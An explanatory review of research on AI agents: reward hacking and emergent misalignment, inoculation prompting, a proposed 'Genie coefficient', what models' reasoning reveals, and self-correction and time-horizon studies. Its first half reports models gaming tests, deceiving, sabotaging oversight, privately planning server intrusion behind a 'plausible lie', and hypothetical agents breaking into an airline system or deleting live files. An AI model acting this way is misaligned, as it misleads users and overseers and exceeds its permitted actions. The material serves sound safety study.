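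Nobody had rewarded the model for sabotage. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After a second stage of training, based on human judgments of its answers, the model behaved well in conversation but still behaved badly in programming work.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, a method that tells the model during training that hacking the tests is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the misconduct spread much less to other behavior. Strict warnings against hacking during training produced more misconduct. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for doing something forbidden learns to do forbidden things in general, whereas a model with permission learns only to hack the tests.

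This is consistent with the finding that instructions not to exploit a task reduce cheating. Those models had finished training when they received the instructions. Anthropic gave its warnings during training, while the environment kept rewarding the model for ignoring them.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They then scored its misconduct in other situations, including ones where it could blackmail someone or frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack. When they trained it with an inoculation prompt, it learned to hack as before, but its misconduct score was about the same as that of models that had never learned to hack. Another outside replication,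 by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

Inoculation is also of limited use if the model keeps cheating after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. Two small models cheated at nearly every opportunity while a sentence in their training prompt told them about a loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. But removing it may have taken away information the models needed to cheat, as well as permission to do so.

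Other experiments suggest that a small amount of further training on ordinary good examples can undo the damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model at OpenAI to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the malicious answers entirely. They also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found that it affected other behavior less than Anthropic had found. It caused no broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

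Retraining on good examples may repair a misaligned model less fully than it appears to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave models that had learned to write insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models then did well on standard questions, but misbehaved again when a question contained a reminder of the bad training, such as a request to format the answer as computer code. Mixing good examples with bad ones from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3 percent of the time on questions with a reminder. Models trained with inoculation prompts also misbehaved when reminded of their training, though less so if they had learned from their own answers or from examples that included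 reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial training sets, and the models that companies sell may behave better. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, would sabotage research, and found no cases of it. AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

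None of the training in these experiments taught the models anything false about what people want.

### The Genie coefficient

Most of these tests check for cheating on a score. Ordinary users ask for things without setting a score, so an agent can fail the user in other ways. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, a 2026 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

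The essay uses a joke to show why users cannot close the gap by writing better requests. The joke comes from a 1987 book by Winograd, who wrote the sentence about the councillors, and Fernando Flores. Somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. They can't see it, so they ask where, and are told that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The first answer was true, and to rule it out in advance, the questioner would have had to say that the water must be liquid, drinkable and in a container. A determined pedant could still find a way around that. People manage because a reasonable listener guesses that the speaker is thirsty, or asks.

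The essay distinguishes two ways for an agent to fail like the genie in a folk tale. In the first, named after the god Dionysus, who granted King Midas his golden touch, the agent follows the words of the request but not its meaning. For example, it buys a coffee plantation when the user asks for coffee. In the second, named after the golem of Prague, the agent does what the user wanted without regard for the harm it causes. It might break into an airline's database to force a reservation when the user asks for a seat on a full flight.

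Common sense plays a different role in each of the two failures. The agent that buys the plantation may not have understood the request, while the agent that breaks into the airline understood it well but either didn't know its user would object or had no reason to care. A single mistake can combine both failures, as when the storage agent in the earlier example lowers the bill by deleting the firm's live files.

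The measure excludes errors of plain incompetence, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, because they are not genie's errors. It also excludes cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

People would have to judge whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Schneier on Security suggests testing agents in a walled-off copy of a real system with real tools, and including some tasks that nobody could do honestly. Each task would contain a tempting misreading or shortcut. Testers could also make the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. They would run each model in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it may act), because a cautious harness might prevent a failure that would otherwise occur.

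Scores would take account of the harm that mistakes cause. Suppose one agent misreads 20 requests out of 1,000, at a cost of 5 dollars each, while another misreads only one but destroys contracts worth 50,000 dollars. The second agent would rank higher on a simple count of mistakes, despite doing 500 times as much damage. The test would also have to penalize agents that refuse everything or ask the user too many questions, since they could otherwise avoid mistakes by never acting.

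Nobody has yet built the proposed test, so it has no scores. Its hardest problem may be determining what a reasonable person would think. Whiting and Watts found that people disagree about many statements that somebody considered obvious, and judges would probably disagree about some requests too, though presumably not about the airline. The coefficient might therefore work best for serious failures, where it matters most, and less well for minor questions such as whether a user who asked for coffee wanted it iced.

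A good score would show that an agent usually acts on what people mean. An agent could score badly because it misunderstood them or because it understood but did something else, and the score alone would not show which.

### What a model's own account can prove

One way to test whether a model understands what a user wants is to ask it. When asked, o3 said that its hacks did not match the user's intentions. Its answer refutes the suggestion that it had no idea what users want, but doesn't show that it considered the user's wishes while it was hacking the task.

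People who call the white of an egg the "yolk" in the children's rhyming game know the right answer a moment later, so a model that answers correctly afterwards may also have just slipped the first time. A model's later answer is weaker evidence than a person's in one respect, because the follow-up question suggests that something was wrong, and models have learned in training to agree with people who seem to disapprove.

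A program can cheat on a task without any concept of a user or of what the user wants. *EvilGenie* describes an early case in which a program that improved code by trial and error had to produce a sorted list. It returned an empty list, which passed because the check tested only whether the items were in order.

A model's writing during a task is more informative. The fragment in which o3 called real training unnecessary for scoring appeared during the task, and shows that o3 was thinking about the score as separate from the work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares a model that breaks a game's rules to a child who puts a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, perhaps by accident. It gives two reasons to think that the models usually broke the rules on purpose. In their written reasoning, some models stated the rules and rejected legitimate moves before cheating.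 Models that cheated once in a session also almost always cheated again, which would be odd if the first time had been an accident.

Repetition is the weaker of these two reasons, because a person with a wrong belief about the rules would also break them repeatedly, and would be surprised to hear it. A wrong belief can hardly explain why a model breaks a rule it has just restated.

Written reasoning also helps people check an agent's work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports results from a collection of 3,632 agent runs that contained hacks. A language model judge caught 62 percent of them when it could read the agents' reasoning, with open references to hacking edited out, and 44 percent when it could see only the commands and their results. In both cases it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest runs as hacks. The experimenters had told these agents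 to hack, so agents that cheat unprompted may reveal more or less in their reasoning.

But the reasoning a model writes down may not include everything that influenced its action, and most developers show outsiders only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mention the possibility of cheating more often after reasoning training. They could not tell whether these models thought about cheating more or just wrote down more of their thoughts about it.

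Models can also write falsehoods. In the Anthropic study, the cheating model reasoned privately that its real goal was to break into the company's servers, then prepared what it called a plausible lie about wanting to help people. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more worrying tendencies would probably have shown too. METR says it could become more concerned if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It approves of OpenAI's practice of not punishing models for what they write in their reasoning, because punishment would give them a reason to hide it.

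Even when a model's statements seem sincere, they can be a poor guide to how it will behave after more training. Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards it spoke well of hacking, defended that opinion in debate and approved of its own hacks. When it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. According to the theory behind inoculation, learning to hack should have done no further harm. The model seems to have kept its associations between hacking and other misconduct, despite what it had learned to say about hacking.

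Experiments that change what the model knows avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on its honesty. If a model hacks a task when the request is vague but stops when it is clear, it may not have known that the user would mind, or it may have known but given this little weight until the user insisted. Hacking that continues after a clear request is easier to interpret. If a model has just read an instruction not to write special code for the tests and writes it anyway, it has been told what the user wants. It might have lost track of the instruction partway through, but teaching it more about what people generally mean would not have helped.

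## How often AI agents recover from their own errors

Agents also make mistakes that don't involve cheating. Researchers first tested self-correction on short questions, which are easy to mark, and have only recently counted how often agents recover from mistakes during longer tasks.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models a question, told them to review their answer for problems, then showed them the review and asked the question again. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right. After two rounds of review, every model scored lower on every test than it had at first.

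| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 | School maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 | Everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

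GPT-3.5 answered three quarters of the everyday common-sense questions correctly, but its score halved when it checked its work. The questions were multiple-choice, and the wrong options were often related to the question. Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of these wrong options. In their view, the underlying fault was that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

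Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same everyday questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. But this help prevents a model from abandoning a right answer, and it isn't available to an agent doing real work.

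Debate between copies of the same model did not help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school maths problems for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, and got 83.0 percent right. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2 percent. The benefit came from making several attempts, and the copies' criticism of one another added nothing.

In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reported that self-correction works when a model gets reliable feedback from outside itself or has been trained at large scale to correct its errors. Developers have since done a great deal of this training.

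### What changed after 2023

Newer models gain more from revising their answers, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) tested five of them on questions and word games, again without outside feedback. Averaged over the models, the revised answers were better on every benchmark.

The largest gains came on a logic puzzle in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find, but the model can easily check one by going through the formula piece by piece. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on this puzzle and made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1 percent of cases. But on difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

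Part of the improvement may come from extra thinking rather than from finding errors. Stav and colleagues compare two attempts with one, but not with a majority vote, the comparison that had overturned the claims for debate. The strongest model they tested, a version of Gemini Pro, gained only 1.1 to 1.4 points on the hard questions. They suggest that such a model may already correct itself while it reasons, before its first answer. If so, the 2023 method misses most of the self-correction in current models, because it starts only after the model has answered.

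*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) still reported that unaided self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning. That remains fair as long as the emphasis is on "reliably", because the benefit depends heavily on how easy the answer is to check.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the error is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model explains the mistake when it appears in the user's message, but stops after the wrong answer when it appears in its own reply.

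Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as one minus the ratio of two success rates. For example, a model that corrects 80 percent of the errors that come from a user and 28 percent of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 openly available models without reasoning training.

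Those models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they let stand, which counts against the idea that common sense automatically brings self-correction. However, the blind spot seems to come from training and is fairly easy to shrink. The examples developers use to teach a model how to answer are mostly polished, correct replies. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hold on", which often introduce a correction. The typical example contained none in several ordinary training collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. People rarely leave their corrections in finished writing, so the text models learn from contains what people know but few examples of them catching a mistake.

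After Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot on maths problems shrank by 76 percent, although hardly any of the examples were about maths. Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better and needed no training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12 percent of the planted errors, and after 87 percent when Tsui added "Wait".

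Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's. This makes sense because developers reward these models for reaching a correct final answer, so a model can earn more reward by catching its wrong steps. Similar training also made models game their tasks more often in experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Such training gives a model practice at catching errors that lower its reward, which are not always the errors that matter to the user.

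Planted errors are also easier to correct than real ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models may not have known enough to recognize most of the others, although the experiment can't establish this. The results for "Wait" may overstate its benefit too, because Tsui added it after text already known to be wrong. In the 2023 tests, asking models to look again also led them to give up right answers.

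### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A stronger model may correct a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found this in a small experiment with 500 school maths problems. GPT-3.5 got 168 of them wrong and corrected 45 (26.8 percent) when told to check its solutions. DeepSeek-Chat, easily the strongest of the three models tested, got only 30 wrong and corrected 5 (16.7 percent).

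Li proposes that a stronger model avoids the easy errors, so its remaining errors are harder to repair. About 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were in arithmetic, compared with 22 percent of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model can often fix a wrong sum by redoing it, but if it has misread the problem, it will probably misread it again.

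This could explain the whole difference. Suppose that both models repair 38 percent of their arithmetic errors and 10 percent of all others. GPT-3.5 would then repair 0.62 × 38 + 0.38 × 10, or about 27 percent of its errors, and DeepSeek 0.22 × 38 + 0.78 × 10, or about 16 percent. These results are close to the real figures, even though the calculation assumes that the models are equally good at correcting any given kind of error. DeepSeek would still be the better choice for the work, since it had 25 wrong answers left after checking and GPT-3.5 had 123.

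The third model fits this explanation less well. About 37 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's errors were in arithmetic, so by the same calculation it should have corrected about 20 percent of its errors, but it corrected 29 percent. The explanation also relies on the models' classifications of their own errors. DeepSeek made so few errors that the original difference could be chance. Its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, which includes GPT-3.5's rate. Li's stronger evidence is that when the models could check and re-solve up to three times, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 67.9 percent and DeepSeek's only to 20.0 percent.

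Li also measured separately how often models noticed their errors and how often they fixed them. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed almost three times as many, apparently by solving the problem again and getting it right by chance. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 percent and fixed 27 percent. Since the test included only wrong solutions, a model that labeled every solution wrong would have got a perfect score for noticing.

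### Agents at work on a computer

An agent using a computer can see what happened after each click, which gives it feedback that a model reviewing a sum doesn't get. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 step-by-step records of such work, called traces, and found 1,403 errors. They named the collection ReInBench. In 986 of the traces, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used browsers, documents and spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

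Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered when a later step shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone without outside help. The agent does not have to finish the task. In one trace, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem at the next step, and three steps later reopened the airline's site and resumed the search.

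Two language models first marked the errors and recoveries independently. Automatic rules and another model check flagged doubtful cases, and three graduate researchers then verified every label by hand. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while they judged, and they may not have looked for errors that both models had missed.

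The agents recovered from 54.8 percent of errors on the computer-use tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8 percent on the Web tasks (66 of 201).

| Model | Tasks | Traces | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
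| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The low figure for Web tasks does not mean that GPT-5 is worse at correcting itself, because it did different tasks with different software. Its traces also contained no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence of any recovery.

The two Claude models make a better comparison, since they come from one developer and worked on the same set of tasks. The newer one recovered from 65.9 percent of its errors and the older one from 45.6 percent. On tasks where all three computer-use models went wrong, the figures were 64.4 and 43.8 percent, so the gap was not just due to which tasks gave each model trouble. The newer model also made about half as many errors per trace. This differs from Li's experiment, in which the stronger model repaired a smaller share of its errors. Visible feedback may explain the difference, because a misplaced click shows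 up on the screen and a misread maths problem doesn't. Of the experiments described so far, this comparison best supports the idea that self-correction improves with capability.

Some of these recoveries were hardly self-correction, however. In 172 of the 725, nothing in the trace showed that the agent had noticed an error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already established which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages before choosing the right one. If we count only recoveries where the trace shows that the agent noticed an error, the rate for the whole collection falls from 52 to 39 percent.

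When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps on computer-use tasks and three on Web tasks. They usually recognized the error in about one step, but the time they needed to repair it varied much more. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. These figures exclude errors that agents never repaired, so they do not show that waiting a few steps is generally enough.

Agents sometimes repaired an error without removing its cause, and later made the same type of error again. Duan and colleagues found 613 pairs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another, and in 200 of these the second error was of the same type as the first. Agents recovered from 76.0 percent of these repeated errors, compared with 47.5 percent when the second error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent learned something from the first repair that it could reuse. Another possibility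 is that some types of error are easy to fix every time.

Agents that repaired only some of their errors completed the task about as often as agents that repaired none. The completion rate was 60.0 percent in traces where the agent repaired every marked error, 18.0 percent where it repaired only some, and 20.6 percent where it repaired none. One remaining error may be enough to ruin a task. But a trace needs at least two errors to fall into the group with partial repairs, so that group probably contains harder tasks. Easy tasks also make both repair and success more likely, so the gap between 60 and 20 percent probably exaggerates how much the repairs helped.

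A supervisor could save effort by stepping in only for errors that the agent will not fix. Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts whether an agent will fix an error, based on the task and up to five recent steps. It was right about three quarters of the time, but it missed between 25 and 41 percent of the errors that agents never fixed, depending on the model. They did not test whether stepping in based on these predictions would have helped.

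All four models are older than the current leading ones, and the difference between the two Claude models suggests that newer agents would do better. People didn't do the same tasks, so the 54.8 percent isn't comparable with the detection rates from studies of human error. The errors were wrong clicks, bad tool calls, misread requirements and false assumptions, which are slips and mistaken plans. As far as anyone can tell from the traces, the agents were trying to do what the user had asked, so their recovery rates don't show how often an agent would give up a mistaken goal.

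### Training agents to recover

Small models recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) evaluated Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model, on two tests of multi-step tool use, one based on conversations with customers. The model made at least one error in 83.7 percent of its runs and later repaired 18.7 percent of its faulty steps. It repaired all its errors in 14.2 percent of the faulty runs, and in 3.4 percent of those on the customer conversations.

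These figures are not directly comparable with those from ReInBench. Repeating a failed command ten times without ever getting past it would probably count as one unrepaired error for Duan and colleagues, but as up to ten for Li and Cai. In addition, a language model did all the labelling for Qwen3-8B. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the ability to recover is far from universal among models that can use tools.

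When Li and Cai trained an agent with rewards for completing tasks, it made fewer errors but repaired about the same share of them as before. Their method adds practice at recovery. A stronger model examines a run that went badly and writes a hint, and the agent resumes from a saved point with that hint. The agent's reward depends on how much better it does than in the original run. The training removes the hint when it updates the agent, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

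In one run, an agent had to set a budget limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan in a tool that took amounts in dollars. The agent entered 20,000, noticed in its reasoning that this was the amount in yuan, and changed the limit to 2,857.14. Such corrections remained uncommon. The share of faulty steps that the model repaired was only 2.5 points higher than after ordinary training, while its overall task score rose from 41.3 to 45.4. Most of the improvement in task score therefore probably came from other changes, such as making fewer errors.

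Training may work better when the error is easy to detect. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model to diagnose a failed tool call and write a corrected one, and reports a significant improvement in recovery. A program that rejects a command usually returns an error message, so the agent does not have to detect the failure on its own.

An agent may plan badly even after it has found an error. In *ParaRecover* (2026), a test in which agents run several tools at once, models were fairly good at locating errors but much worse at revising their plans efficiently. More than 89 percent of their plans could still complete the task in later rounds, often with redundant calls and further errors. For many jobs, those extra calls and errors would be acceptable as long as the first error had done no lasting harm.

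### Damage that outlasts the error

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an agent that has deleted or corrupted files may still have to work with the damage after it understands what it did. They gave agents a way to restore both their files and their record of the task to an earlier point, while keeping notes on what had failed. They tested this with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 82 engineering tasks.

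Agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on from where they were, and did better than agents that started again with notes from earlier attempts. Progress levelled off earliest for the agents that carried on. The test software showed every agent the first requirement it had failed, so the agents did not have to find every error themselves.

Rewinding restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot undo a request the agent has already sent over the network, such as one to delete a firm's backups from an online storage service.

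## How people and AI agents compare on long tasks

An agent that repairs half of its errors may still fail most long jobs, because a long job gives it more chances to make an error it never repairs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one unrepaired error ruins the job. It has an even chance of getting through 69 steps if it repairs no errors (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5), and 138 steps if it repairs half of them. How quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer may therefore be some evidence of how well people and agents repair their errors.

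### Measuring a time horizon

The best data come from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled people made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

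METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it reached 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes.

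Horizons are measured in minutes of human work, and agents usually finish much faster. The number of minutes also depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

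Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to agents getting better at adapting to their mistakes. They classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up on the task too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, often by submitting an answer without checking it. Because o1's failures came on harder tasks, the two sets are not quite comparable. Still, o1 seems to have been much better at dropping an approach that visibly wasn't working than at looking for faults nobody had pointed out.

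### A constant chance of failure

To explain the agents' curves, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, where minutes measure how long the work would take a human. In survival analysis, this is called a constant hazard rate. The agent's success rate would then fall with task length as a sample's radioactivity falls over time, and its time horizon would be its half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

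The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. A constant hazard would be expected if long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. Ord takes the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

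People did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20 percent of tasks that took 12 hours. Ord says the model predicts 6.25 percent for 12-hour tasks, but he gets this by halving the success rate each time the length doubles. By his own rule, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the prediction should be 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent. The gap between people's results and the prediction is therefore much larger than he reported. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failed steps, but warned that the curve might have another cause.

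### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls during the task, so the longer a person or agent has gone without failing, the less likely they are to fail in the next minute. If k is above 1, the hazard rises.

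Hamilton found values of k below 1 for people and for every model. The value was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Better models had longer time scales, but k showed no clear relation to a model's size or ability. On this reading, developers had made agents less likely to fail in general without giving them the human pattern, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

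Ord accepted the result within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He describes the agents' values of k as clustering around 0.6, at the low end of Hamilton's range.

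Suppose that a person and two agents all have the same 50 percent horizon, T. The Weibull curve is then S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k). On a task eight times as long as T, a person with k = 0.37 has (t/T)^k = 8^0.37 ≈ 2.16, so their chance of success is 0.5^2.16, or about 22 percent. The last two columns assume that T is an hour and a half.

| Shape of the curve | Success at one eighth of T (11 minutes) | Success at eight times T (12 hours) |
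|---|---|---|
| k = 0.37 (people) | 73% | 22% |
| k = 0.6 (agents, according to Ord) | 82% | 9% |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 0.4% |

With the same horizon, the person is more than twice as likely as the agent with k = 0.6 to finish the 12-hour task, but fails more than a quarter of the 11-minute tasks. That failure rate doesn't look much like better self-correction, because a skilled programmer who can do half of all 90-minute tasks should seldom fail an 11-minute one, unless the people or the tasks of each length vary a lot.

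### Whether people correct errors better

Hamilton and Ord both regard better error correction as a natural explanation for humans' lower k, but good repair alone does not make k small. The agent in the earlier example doubled its range from 69 to 138 steps by repairing half of its errors, yet its hazard stayed constant at half the original level. Repairing errors at a steady rate changes the time scale λ but leaves the shape k the same. The hazard would fall during a task only if the person made fewer errors or repaired a larger share of them as the work went on, perhaps because they had come to know the program they were fixing. This is plausible, but it depends on learning during the task as much as on correcting errors.

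The measured hazard can also fall when nobody improves. Suppose everyone has a constant hazard, but half of the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. On tasks of an hour and a half, 12.5 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second succeed, which averages to 51 percent. On 12-hour tasks, almost nobody in the first group succeeds, but 44 percent of the second does, which averages to 22 percent. These averages are close to METR's human figures. The hazard seems to fall only because the weaker people drop out of the count early. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and it is a serious one because METR's human data combine many people whose skills varied considerably. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, and outside contractors did most of the others.

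METR's payments may have distorted the curve further. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so they could earn more by guessing or moving on when a task looked unpromising. Kwa and colleagues saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. If the same share of people quit tasks of every length, success on short tasks falls well below 100 percent, which flattens the curve and lowers k. METR considers the resulting human horizon of about an hour and a half artificially low, because it was paying people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

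The eight-hour research tasks, which were among the longest, had an unusual pass mark. People tried to get the best score they could in the time, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of them would pass almost by definition. They could also use AI tools, which METR acknowledges may have raised their scores. METR had few tasks of that length, including these.

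Each agent's curve combines results from different tasks. Longer tasks are usually also harder, and tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increased as human time went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steeply. An agent that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Where longer tasks are no harder, an agent's success rate would also appear to fall slowly with task length, whatever happens while it works. For 29 percent of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because METR had no usable measurement.

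Even the choice of curve is unsettled, because METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit about equally well. Hamilton found that each was better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two curves nearly coincide where data are plentiful but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the 99 percent horizon is about a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Firms would want to know that horizon before trusting an agent with files it could permanently delete, but METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

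### What repeated attempts reveal

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that fitting a better curve to the same success rates cannot solve the mixing problem. If tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 can come from agents whose hazard during any one task has a shape of 0.6 or anything higher, including 1 or 2, so the fitted value is only a lower limit. When Zhao simulated a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fit gave a k of 0.53. A result like the one that changed Ord's mind can therefore appear even if his original theory is correct.

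To get around this, Zhao looks at how often an agent succeeds at the same task twice. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once, because both require working for two hours without failing. If the hazard falls during a task, the two one-hour attempts are harder, because the agent has to get through the risky early part twice. If it rises, they are easier, because the agent never reaches the riskier second hour. Comparing the two success rates gives evidence about how the hazard changes during a task, even when tasks vary in difficulty.

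METR's data did not clearly show a falling hazard for any of the models, and they pointed to a rising one for five leading models in METR's first release. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Under a constant hazard, that length would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, but on average it was between two fifths and a half.

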